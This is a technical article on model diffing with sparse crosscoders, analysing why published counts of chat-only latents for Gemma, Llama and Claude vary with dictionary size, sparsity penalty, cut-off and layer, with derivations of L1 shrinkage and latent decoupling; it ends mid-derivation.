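# How dictionary size, sparsity, random seed and layer change counts of new features in chat models

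## What a count of new chat features measures

Model diffing is the study of how further training changes the inside of a neural network. Much of it compares base models with chat models. A *base model* is trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A *chat model* is a base model trained further on conversations, so that it follows instructions and answers as an assistant. Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B each come in both versions (the last number gives the size in billions of adjustable weights). The further training takes far less computing power than the original training, so its effects on the network are probably limited in scope. Yet many of the behaviours that matter for safety enter at this stage, including refusals and the habit of flattering users. A list of what the chat model contains and the base model lacks should therefore be useful and fairly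 short.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the *crosscoder*, a tool for drawing up such lists, and other groups soon applied it to open models. Researchers often summarize a list by counting the features that only the chat model seems to use. For Gemma 2 2B at a single layer, published counts run from 134 to 3,176. The same team produced both figures by comparing the same two models at the same layer, so neither the models nor the layer can explain the difference.

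### From activations to latents

A language model splits text into tokens, each about the size of a short word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *activation* at that layer. In Gemma 2 2B, each activation contains 2,304 numbers, which also makes it a vector with a length and a direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

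Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, name two assumptions behind most attempts to interpret these arrows. One is that a model represents concepts as directions (strictly, as low-dimensional subspaces), so an activation contains a component along a "refusal" direction when the model is refusing. The other is that a model can store many more concepts than it has dimensions if each concept is present on only a few inputs.

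If both hold, it should be possible to take an activation apart into the handful of concepts present in it. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) attempts this for one model. It is a small separate network with an encoder and a decoder. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for each entry $i$ in a large dictionary, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active entries to make a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

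$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

Here $e_i$ is the encoder vector of entry $i$, $b_i$ is a number that sets how easily the entry fires, $d_i$ is its decoder vector, and $b$ is a constant vector. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so an entry is either off or on to some positive degree. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small, averaged over many tokens:

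$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity term, which adds a penalty for every active entry, and the constant $\lambda$ scales that penalty.

A dictionary entry of this kind is called a *latent*. It consists of a rule for when it fires and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction. Training produces latents without labels, so a researcher adds a description afterwards, usually by looking at the passages on which the latent fires most strongly. Many papers call latents "features", which makes it easy to forget that a latent is only a candidate for something the model itself uses.

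### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is an SAE that works on two models at once. The researcher runs the same text through the base and the chat model and records, for each token, the activation at the same layer of each, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$. One encoder reads both and computes a single strength for each latent $j$:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j)$$

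Each latent has two decoder vectors, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. The crosscoder uses one set of them to rebuild the base activation and the other to rebuild the chat activation:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Suppose a latent fires with strength 3 on some token, and its decoder vectors have length 1 for the chat model and 0.2 for the base model. The latent then adds a vector of length 3 to the chat reconstruction and one of length 0.6 to the base reconstruction. The strength is the same for both models, so these contributions can differ only because of the decoder vectors, which are fixed after training.

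The loss in the original design has a reconstruction error for each model and a sparsity term:

$$L = \lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

Newer crosscoders often drop the last term and limit the number of active latents directly, as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does.

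The loss penalizes the sum of the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors, which affects the count. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this encourages latents with a substantial decoder in only one model, whereas penalizing the joint length of the two vectors produces no such latents. Some of the tendency to sort latents into "chat" and "base" therefore comes from the loss rather than from differences between the models.

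### Which latents count as chat-only

If the base model has no use for a latent, training should leave its base decoder close to zero. Minder and colleagues turn this into a score, the *relative norm difference*:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right)$$

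The score is 0 when only the base decoder has nonzero length, 0.5 when the two decoders are equally long, and 1 when only the chat decoder has nonzero length. For the latent with a chat decoder of length 1 and a base decoder of length 0.2, the fraction is (1 − 0.2)/1 = 0.8, so the score is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9.

Minder and colleagues class a latent as *chat-only* if it scores from 0.9 to 1, *base-only* from 0 to 0.1 and *shared* from 0.4 to 0.6. "Chat-only" is looser than it sounds, since the base decoder can be up to a fifth as long as the chat decoder. "Shared" is fairly strict, because the shorter decoder must be at least 80% as long as the longer one.

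Latents that score between these bands belong to no class and are not counted. Minder and colleagues also scored a smaller crosscoder that another group had trained on the same two Gemma models. Of its 16,384 latents, 14,652 were shared, 265 were chat-only and 98 were base-only. The remaining 1,369, about five times the number of chat-only latents, were in no class. They would include a latent whose chat decoder is three times as long as its base decoder, although that difference looks like a sizeable effect of chat training.

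Other groups compute the score differently. *crosscoder model diff replication*, the code behind that smaller crosscoder, divides the chat decoder's length by the sum of the chat and base decoders' lengths. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, divide the base decoder's length by that sum. They credit their formula to Lindsey and colleagues. Minder and colleagues credit theirs to the same source, but the two formulas agree only at 0, 0.5 and 1. The table compares the formulas for a chat decoder of length 1.

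| Base decoder length | Relative norm difference | Class by that score | Chat decoder's share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | chat-only | 1.00 |
| 0.11 | 0.94 | chat-only | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | chat-only, at the limit | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | none | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | shared, at the limit | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | shared | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.10 | base-only, at the limit | 0.17 |

A cut-off of 0.9 on the share requires the base decoder to be no more than a ninth as long as the chat decoder, so it can only give an equal or smaller count from the same dictionary. The bands also vary. The replication code treats every latent with a share between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared, while Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a latent exclusive only if its share is above 0.95 or below 0.05. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits a mixture of bell curves to the shares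 and takes the class boundaries from the fit, so the boundaries change with the data. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) measures a decoder's length by adding up the absolute values of its entries instead of taking the Euclidean length. These differences make a count hard to compare with others unless it is reported with its formula and cut-off.

All of these scores depend only on decoder length, so a latent whose two decoders have equal length counts as shared even if they point in different directions. Among a million latents, Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared ones whose two decoders had very low or even negative correlation. They suspected that the chat model was using an old concept in a new way. If they were right, those latents reflect changes from chat training that any count of chat-only latents leaves out.

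### The settings behind a count

Before anyone can score a latent, someone has to train the dictionary, and that takes a series of decisions.

The *sparsity penalty* keeps the number of active latents low, either by penalizing each activation, as in the loss above (the L1 penalty), or by keeping only the strongest activations in a batch of tokens (BatchTopK). *L0* is the average number of latents active on one token, and Minder and colleagues aimed for 100 in both of their Gemma crosscoders. The *dictionary size* is the number of latents available. Those two crosscoders had 73,728, and the one Lindsey and colleagues trained for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had 1 million. The *random seed* fixes the random starting values of the weights, and the replication code lists only one seed, 49. The *layer* determines which stage of the model's processing the activations come from. Minder and colleagues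 chose layer 13 of 26 because they expected the richest representations in the middle, but other layers can be used. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* describes ready-made SAEs for every layer of the newer Gemma 3 models. The *model pair* determines what kind of training the comparison can detect, since a researcher may also compare a chat model with a copy trained further on, say, medical text.

The choice of text also affects the count. So does any rescaling of the activations, because the score compares decoder lengths, which tend to be greater for a model with larger activations.

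### Entries, directions and concepts

Readers can interpret a count of chat-only latents as the number of dictionary entries, of directions the base model lacks, or of concepts the model learned in chat training. These claims differ greatly in strength.

The count is correct as a number of entries, and anyone with the trained weights can recompute it. But entries do not correspond one to one with what a person would call concepts. Lindsey and colleagues report that most of their model-exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired roughly ten times as often as shared ones, many of them on seemingly unrelated passages, as if several concepts had to fit into one entry. Separate entries can also cover what is arguably a single concept. Among the 134 chat-only latents in one of the Gemma crosscoders, Minder and colleagues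 describe two that fire when a user states something false. They differ mainly in that one responds more strongly to the formatting tokens that mark off turns in a conversation. Both add to the count, although people could reasonably disagree about whether they are one new concept or two.

A count of new features also leaves out whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, which includes a good deal of the difference between the base and chat models. Minder and colleagues fed base-model activations into the upper layers of the Gemma chat model and measured how far its predictions moved. Replacing the base activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat activations removed 59% of the discrepancy over full responses. Using only the chat model's reconstruction error removed slightly more. Over the first nine tokens, the reconstruction did much better than the error, so the dictionary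 does capture much of what makes a response start like a chat response.

A short base decoder shows only that the crosscoder does not use the latent to rebuild the base activations. The base model may still represent the direction, so the count cannot be read as a number of missing directions. Minder and colleagues name two ways this can happen. In *Complete Shrinkage*, the L1 penalty pushes the base decoder to zero although the base model uses the latent. In *Latent Decoupling*, other latents rebuild the same content on the base side. They found some direct evidence of Latent Decoupling in their L1 crosscoder, where 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent had almost parallel decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. These pairs involve a small part of the dictionary's 3,176 chat-only latents, but the search could catch only near-exact duplicates and would miss a direction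 that the base side assembles from several latents.

Experiments on behaviour support the same conclusion. Kassem and colleagues studied models with narrow extra training, such as one trained to believe falsely that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. They took the latents most skewed towards the fine-tuned model and added their decoder vectors to the activations of the original model, which had not been trained on the false documents. The original model normally rejected the claim about the oven, but endorsed it when the vector was added, so its later layers could already act on that direction. This does not prove that the original model ever produces the direction on its own, and the result was weaker for a model trained to prefer cats, where the added vector evoked animals in general. Still, it is risky to describe a latent as "absent from the base model" when it has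 passed only a decoder-length test. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also treats that test as noisy, and proposes modelling the change in a network's computation directly instead.

The claim about new concepts is the hardest to support, and would be even with a perfect crosscoder. Minder and colleagues give an example in which both models represent a concept by the same direction. Both models use it on some text, only the chat model uses it on other text, and only the base model uses it on still other text. One latent cannot describe all three situations, because it has a single strength for both models on each token. The ideal crosscoder would therefore learn a shared latent, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent, one for each situation. The chat-only latent would be accurate and its base decoder really would be zero, but chat training would have changed where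 an existing concept applies rather than added a new one.

This may be common in practice. In 60% of the 109 near-parallel pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, and in some they almost never fired together. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built artificial data for two "models" with the same set of features, varying only how often a feature appeared in both at once. The crosscoder represented features that rarely coincided as exclusive to one model, in similar numbers for each. They had seen the same symmetry between real base and fine-tuned models, which is puzzling if exclusive latents represent things learned and things forgotten. They suggest, for example, that the base model may already have a feature for an assistant declining a request, while the fine-tuned model may have a similar one that also includes context from the user's message. They offer this as at most a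 partial explanation, and the smaller Gemma crosscoder lacks the symmetry, with 265 chat-only latents and 98 base-only.

Minder and colleagues list as a limitation that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new latent from an existing one that has started to fire in new places. *Latent Scaling*, their check on chat-only latents, cannot distinguish them either. It uses least squares to find the multiple of a latent's contribution to the chat model that best fits the base activations. In a simplified case that they work out, this multiple equals the strength of the concept in the base model times the probability that the concept is present there when the latent fires. When an old concept fires in new places, it is absent from the base activations on those tokens, so the multiple is close to zero. The latent then passes the check and is labeled *chat-specific*.

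Lindsey and colleagues describe another comparison that does look for reuse. It applies an SAE trained on the base model to both models and identifies, for each prompt, which of the base model's latents become active only in the chat model. They don't settle when this gives a more accurate picture than a crosscoder, but they suspect that crosscoders do better when fine-tuning makes up a larger share of the total training.

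## The counts published for Claude, Gemma and Llama

Three groups have trained eight crosscoders on base and chat versions of Claude, Gemma and Llama and published counts from them. Lindsey and colleagues published the earliest count, for Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained their crosscoder on middle-layer activations with the L1 penalty and compared the decoder lengths. The latents fell into three obvious clusters: a large one shared by both models, and one of between four and five thousand latents specific to each model. Some latents specific to the base model represented human-assistant exchanges that clash with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. The researchers picked these examples by hand and asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting. They did not publish a cut-off, the L0 or a description of the training text. Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders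 cannot repeat the count under a different counting rule.

*Crosscoder model diff replication* repeated the experiment on the open Gemma 2 2B models, training a smaller dictionary on 400 million tokens. Half of these came from the Pile, a large public collection of documents, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations between people and chatbots. The settings were based on experience with SAEs and were not tuned systematically. The three clusters appeared again, but with about 225 latents for the chat model and only about 60 for the base model. The replication could not determine whether the imbalance came from Gemma or from its own set-up, and it examined only a handful of latents closely. One chat latent fires at the end of an instruction, often just before the reply, and one base latent seems to fire as the assistant begins to reply, so the two respond to almost the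 same moment in a conversation even though they are at opposite ends of the score.

Minder and colleagues trained the other six crosscoders, two for each of three model pairs (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B). For each pair, they trained one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, at a similar L0. Their recount of the replication crosscoder is in a separate row.

In the table, a dash marks anything the developers did not state. The cut-off is the lowest relative norm difference at which a latent counts as chat-only, and the last column is the chat-only count divided by the dictionary size.

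| Crosscoder | Layer | Dictionary size | Penalty | L0 | Training text | Cut-off | Chat-only | Base-only | Chat-only share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | middle | 1 million | L1 | – | – | – | 4,000–5,000 | 4,000–5,000 | 0.4–0.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, replication | 13 of 26 | 16,384 | L1 | 81 | Pile, LMSYS chats | – | about 225 | about 60 | 1.4% |
| The same crosscoder, recounted | 13 of 26 | 16,384 | L1 | 81 | Pile, LMSYS chats | 0.9 | 265 | 98 | 1.6% |
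| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 26 | 73,728 | L1 | about 100 | FineWeb, LMSYS chats | 0.9 | 3,176 | 1,437 | 4.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 26 | 73,728 | BatchTopK | 100 | FineWeb, LMSYS chats | 0.9 | 134 | 5 | 0.18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | L1 | 201 | – | 0.9 | 2,442 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | BatchTopK | 200 | – | 0.9 | 97 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | – | – | L1 | 110 | – | 0.9 | 1,844 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | – | – | BatchTopK | 100 | – | 0.9 | 17 | – | – |

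The Gemma rows use the same layer, although the block numbers in the code differ. The replication uses the input to block 14, and Minder and colleagues use the output of block 13. Both number the blocks from zero, so these are the same activations.

The missing values in the Llama rows can only be inferred. Minder and colleagues say they used the same training pipeline for Llama 3.2 1B as for Gemma, whose dictionary has 32 latents for each activation dimension. Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 activation dimensions, so the same factor would give 65,536 latents. The chat-only shares would then be 2.8% with the L1 penalty and 0.03% with BatchTopK. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, which would mean 131,072 latents and shares of 1.9% and 0.07%. The estimates for the 8B model are less certain because the team changed its BatchTopK training. They started the encoder and decoder vectors at a length of 0.3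 instead of 1, and lowered the number of active latents per token from 1,000 to 200 over the first 5,000 steps. A middle layer is a reasonable guess for both Llama models.

### One crosscoder, two counts

The two rows for the replication crosscoder describe the same trained weights. Minder and colleagues found 18% more chat-only latents in it than its developers had, and 63% more base-only latents, so the ratio of chat-only to base-only latents fell from nearly four to less than three. This ratio therefore depends partly on the counting rule, which matters to anyone trying to explain why Gemma has more chat-only than base-only latents.

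The developers did not state what rule gave them 225. Their analysis code plots the chat decoder's share of the summed lengths, but sets limits only for the shared group, which ends at a share of 0.7. The 225 cannot be every latent above 0.7, because that rule is looser than the one Minder and colleagues used and would have to give at least 265. A stricter cut-off is the most likely explanation. A difference in how the two teams scaled the decoder vectors is possible, since the replication rescales each model's activations before training, but it is less likely. A change of scale moves all the scores towards the same end, so it would raise one count and lower the other, and here both went up.

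### Converting between cut-offs

A reader can put cut-offs from different papers on one scale by asking how long the base decoder may be, relative to the chat decoder. Call this ratio $r$. For any latent whose chat decoder is the longer one, the relative norm difference $\Delta$ and the share $s$ are

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{r}{2}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

and eliminating $r$ gives

$$\Delta = \frac{3}{2} - \frac{1}{2s}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{3 - 2\Delta}$$

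The same formulas hold for base-only latents, with $1-\Delta$ and $1-s$ in place of $\Delta$ and $s$. The replication's shared group extends up to a share of 0.7, which corresponds to a relative norm difference of 0.79, so the group includes many latents that Minder and colleagues would leave unclassified.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used the strictest cut-off. They compared a base and a fine-tuned model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller, and set limits of 0.95 and 0.05 on a "relative decoder norm" without giving its formula. If they mean the share, 0.95 equals a relative norm difference of 0.974, and the shorter decoder can be at most a nineteenth as long as the longer one. If they mean the relative norm difference itself, it can be at most a tenth as long. Both limits are stricter than the fifth that Minder and colleagues allow. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did not state how many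 exclusive latents they found, so their crosscoder has no row in the table.

Minder and colleagues list scores and ranks for some individual latents, which is enough to estimate roughly how a stricter cut-off would change the Gemma counts. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top two of the 134 chat-only latents score 0.953 and 0.949. Raising the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.95 would therefore leave one, and raising it to 0.974 would leave none. In the L1 crosscoder, the latent ranked 1,963rd scores 0.964 and the one ranked 2,558th scores 0.947, so a cut-off of 0.95 would leave between 1,963 and 2,557 of the 3,176.

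Raising the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.95 removes between a fifth and two fifths of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, but practically all of the BatchTopK crosscoder's. At 0.9 the L1 crosscoder has 24 times as many chat-only latents as the BatchTopK crosscoder, and at 0.95 it would have about 2,000 times as many or more. The L1 penalty pushes many base decoders almost to zero, whereas even the top BatchTopK latent has a base decoder about 9% as long as its chat decoder.

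The stricter cut-off isn't necessarily better, because it would exclude a latent that affects the chat model's behaviour. This latent scores 0.936 and fires on requests for harmful instructions. Minder and colleagues added its decoder vector to the chat model's activations while the model read a question about making cheese. The model first declined to give instructions, citing the complexity and safety of the process, then offered some general information. The count of 134 depends heavily on the cut-off, so a paper that reports such a count should also show the distribution of scores near the cut-off.

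### Counts and shares rank the crosscoders differently

Sonnet has the highest count in the table, at four to five thousand. The L1 crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B come next, followed by the replication and the BatchTopK crosscoders with far lower counts. Dividing by dictionary size changes the order. The L1 crosscoder for Gemma has the highest share, at 4.3%, and Sonnet falls below the replication, which has less than a tenth as many chat-only latents but a share three to four times as large. Llama 3.1 8B has a higher L1 count than Llama 3.2 1B but probably a lower share, though this depends on estimated dictionary sizes.

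Comparing raw counts makes sense if chat training adds a fixed set of features and every dictionary is large enough to hold them all. A larger dictionary would then find the same features, and their share would fall only because it has more entries. Comparing shares makes sense if the number of chat-only latents grows in proportion to the dictionary, for instance because a larger dictionary splits the same features into narrower ones. The Gemma rows fit neither assumption well. The dictionary of Minder and colleagues is 4.5 times as large as the replication's, so proportional growth from 265 would give about 1,190 chat-only latents, but their L1 crosscoder has 3,176. Something besides size must have contributed, unless the count grows faster than the dictionary.

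A chat-only share also depends on whether the total includes dead latents, which never or almost never fire. Minder and colleagues leave them out of their analyses. After the first of two passes over the training text, 7.8% of the latents in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma were dead. If the finished crosscoder had the same proportion, its chat-only share would be 4.7% of the live latents instead of 4.3% of the whole dictionary. This correction is small, but it could be large for a dictionary with many dead latents.

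Of the two Gemma crosscoders of Minder and colleagues, the one trained with an L1 penalty has 53,569 shared latents (73% of the dictionary) and the one trained with BatchTopK has 62,373 (85%). Another 15,546 latents in the L1 crosscoder and 11,216 in the BatchTopK crosscoder fall in no class, although some of these may be dead. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, these unclassified latents outnumber the 134 chat-only latents by more than 80 to 1. A modest shift in scores across this middle group could change the chat-only count far more than any error in the 134 themselves.

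### Why the rows do not isolate a setting

The table doesn't isolate the effect of each setting. For example, the gap between 265 and 3,176 can't be attributed to the larger dictionary alone. The two crosscoders have the same model pair, layer and type of penalty, and Minder and colleagues applied the same counting rule to both, but the crosscoders differ in many other ways.

The replication has an L0 of 81, compared with about 100 for the larger crosscoder. The non-chat half of the training text comes from the Pile for the replication and from FineWeb's web pages for the larger crosscoder. The replication rescales each model's activations to an average length of 48. Minder and colleagues apparently did not equalize the two models, since they report that larger activations in the chat model shifted their scores towards the chat end. The learning rate and the starting length of the decoder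 vectors also differ. The replication's reconstructions account for about 78% of the variance in the activations, compared with about 84% for the larger L1 crosscoder.

The format of the chats may matter most. Gemma's chat model expects formatting tokens around each turn, called a template. The replication's developers found that this template often broke the base model, so they used plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels. Minder and colleagues later found that 40% of the chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder fire mainly on template tokens. They suggest that the missing template, along with the smaller dictionary, could explain why the replication learned fewer chat-only latents. Nobody has separated these two possible causes, which would take a small crosscoder trained with the template or a large one trained without it.

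Even the strength of the penalty is hard to compare. The replication multiplies its L1 penalty by 2, and Minder and colleagues multiply theirs by about 0.04. However, the replication adds up squared reconstruction errors, whereas Minder and colleagues write their loss with the unsquared length of the error, and the activations are on different scales. L0 gives a better comparison, and by that measure the two crosscoders are fairly close.

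Comparisons with Sonnet are weaker still, because the model, the dictionary size and probably the text all differ, and the cut-off and L0 are unknown. The Llama and Gemma rows come from one team using one counting rule, but they differ in more than the model. Llama 3.1 8B has twice the L0 of Gemma. For both Llama models, Minder and colleagues also replaced several template tokens with ordinary text, such as a row of hash signs, because the models represent some of those tokens very differently. If many chat-only latents in Llama fire on the template, as they do in Gemma, this substitution could directly affect the count.

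The two large Gemma crosscoders, with 3,176 and 134 chat-only latents, are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the table. They share a dictionary size, layer, training text and counting rule, and have nearly the same L0. Besides the penalty, one known difference is the starting length of the encoder and decoder vectors, which was 0.05 for the L1 crosscoder and 1 for the BatchTopK one. Minder and colleagues chose these values because neither crosscoder converged properly without a suitable starting length.

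## Choosing the type of sparsity penalty

The L1 penalty raises the count of chat-only latents through two artifacts, Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling, which both follow from its formula. BatchTopK largely removes them, which accounts for much of the difference in Gemma 2 2B between 3,176 chat-only latents with L1 and 134 with BatchTopK. But BatchTopK is biased towards shared latents, so its count may be too low.

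### Adding the lengths or joining the vectors

The L1 penalty on a latent is its strength times the sum of its two decoder lengths. Lindsey and colleagues considered an alternative, which is to join the two decoder vectors end to end and penalize the length of the single long vector. If the base decoder has length $b$ and the chat decoder length $c$, the two versions charge $b + c$ and $\sqrt{b^2 + c^2}$. What matters for training is how much the charge falls when the base decoder gets slightly shorter:

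$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b}(b + c) = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial b}\sqrt{b^2 + c^2} = \frac{b}{\sqrt{b^2 + c^2}}$$

With the sum, shortening the base decoder reduces the penalty at the same rate at every length, so the best length is exactly zero unless lengthening the decoder improves the base reconstruction enough to outweigh that rate. With the joined vector, the rate falls as the base decoder shrinks. For a chat decoder of length 1, it falls from 0.71 at a base decoder length of $b = 1$ to 0.20 at $b = 0.2$ and 0.05 at $b = 0.05$. It reaches zero at $b = 0$, so even a tiny improvement in the base reconstruction keeps the base decoder above zero.

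Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments. It suits a search for model-specific latents and keeps the loss comparable with that of ordinary SAEs. The sum separates latents into base-only, shared and chat-only clusters, but Lindsey and colleagues note that the joined version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and L0. Minder and colleagues consider the three clean clusters an artifact of the loss.

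### Complete Shrinkage

Take a concept that both models represent along the same direction, but more strongly in the chat model. On the tokens where it occurs, it has size $a_{\text{base}}$ in the base activations and $a_{\text{chat}}$ in the chat activations. One latent represents it and contributes a length $u$ to the base reconstruction and $v$ to the chat reconstruction (its strength times each decoder length). If no other latent contributes along this direction, the part of the original loss that depends on the latent is

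$$(a_{\text{base}} - u)^2 + (a_{\text{chat}} - v)^2 + \lambda (u + v)$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best contributions:

$$u = \max\left(0,\; a_{\text{base}} - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right), \qquad v = \max\left(0,\; a_{\text{chat}} - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The penalty subtracts the same amount from both contributions, so the smaller one reaches zero first. The table shows the calculation for $\lambda = 0.4$ and a concept of size 1 in the chat model.

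| Size in base model | Base contribution | Chat contribution | Relative norm difference | Same score without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the base decoder shrinks to zero even though the concept is 15% as strong in the base model as in the chat model. In the second row, a latent that should be unclassified is classified as chat-only. Without the penalty, a concept passes the 0.9 cut-off for chat-only latents if it is at most 20% as strong in the base model as in the chat model, but in this example the penalty raises that limit to 36%.

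*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes the same shrinkage in ordinary SAEs. It arises because they use the same kind of penalty as the Lasso, a regression method. Shrinkage makes every concept in an SAE look weaker than it is. In a crosscoder, it also distorts the comparison between the models, because subtracting a fixed amount removes a larger share of the smaller contribution.

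Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) report in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that a concept only slightly more important in the chat model can lose its base decoder completely. In the example above, this happens only to weak concepts. A concept with size 0.21 in the chat model and 0.19 in the base model would end up with a chat contribution of 0.01 and no base contribution, whereas sizes of 1 and 0.9 leave the score almost unchanged.

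The amount subtracted depends on the form of the loss and the weight of the penalty. Minder and colleagues define the reconstruction loss as half the unsquared length of each model's error and use a penalty weight of about 0.04. By the same calculation, the subtraction is about 8% of the length of the remaining error, so a crosscoder that reconstructs poorly also shrinks its decoders more.

The part of the concept that the shrunken base decoder doesn't reconstruct stays in the base model's reconstruction error, where a later test can check for it.

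### Latent Decoupling

The other artifact can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Minder and colleagues illustrate it with a concept that has the same direction $d$ and the same strength $\alpha$ in both. The crosscoder can store it as one shared latent with $d$ as both decoder vectors. It can also store it as a pair of latents that fire together, one with $d$ as its base decoder and zero as its chat decoder, the other the reverse. The reconstructions are identical, and so are the L1 penalties:

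$$\underbrace{\alpha\,(\lVert d \rVert + \lVert d \rVert)}_{\text{one shared latent}} \;=\; \underbrace{\alpha\,(\lVert d \rVert + 0)}_{\text{base-only latent}} + \underbrace{\alpha\,(0 + \lVert d \rVert)}_{\text{chat-only latent}} \;=\; 2\alpha \lVert d \rVert$$

The loss doesn't favour a single shared latent over a pair of chat-only and base-only latents, so a concept that chat training left untouched can add one to both the chat-only and base-only counts. The shared latent gives an L0 of 1 and the pair an L0 of 2, but the L1 penalty doesn't depend on the number of active latents.

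The problem is worse when the two models use a concept on partly different tokens. An accurate description takes a shared, a chat-only and a base-only latent, but the L1 crosscoder reaches the same loss with just two. Its chat-only latent fires wherever the chat model uses the concept, and its base-only latent fires wherever the base model does. This saves a dictionary entry, which helps when entries are scarce. However, on some of the tokens where the chat-only latent fires, the base model uses the concept too.

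The 109 near-parallel pairs in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, mentioned earlier, are what this argument predicts.

### How BatchTopK changes the costs

BatchTopK replaces the penalty on decoder length with a limit on the number of active latents. For every token in a batch and every latent, it multiplies the latent's strength by the sum of its decoder lengths. In a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the strengths with the $nk$ largest products and sets the rest to zero. More than $k$ latents can be active on one token if fewer are active on another. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so whether a latent is active no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

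Shortening a base decoder that helps the reconstruction then doesn't lower the loss. In the shrinkage example, the base contribution stays at its true size, and the last column gives the resulting scores. A concept at 15% strength in the base model is still chat-only, but its score is 0.93 instead of 1. This fits the top score of 0.953 in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma.

Latent Decoupling now has a disadvantage too, because the pair takes up two of the available places on each token, while a shared latent takes up one and leaves the other free for another latent. When the two models use a concept in partly different ways, the three-latent description needs only one place on tokens where both use it, while the two-latent description needs two. The three-latent description needs an extra dictionary entry, though, so a small dictionary could still favour the less accurate two-latent description.

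With BatchTopK, latents that are never selected receive no training signal and can die, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* notes for the closely related TopK rule. The usual remedy, which Minder and colleagues also use, is to add a loss term that trains some of the dead latents, typically 512 at a time, to reconstruct what the active latents leave out.

### Latent Scaling

A base decoder of length zero is consistent with a new concept, with Complete Shrinkage and with Latent Decoupling. To tell them apart, Minder and colleagues use Latent Scaling. On token $i$, the latent contributes $f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$ to the chat model, and the multiple of this contribution that best fits the base activations is

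$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\rVert^2$$

This is a least-squares problem with one unknown, and its solution is

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 \, \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

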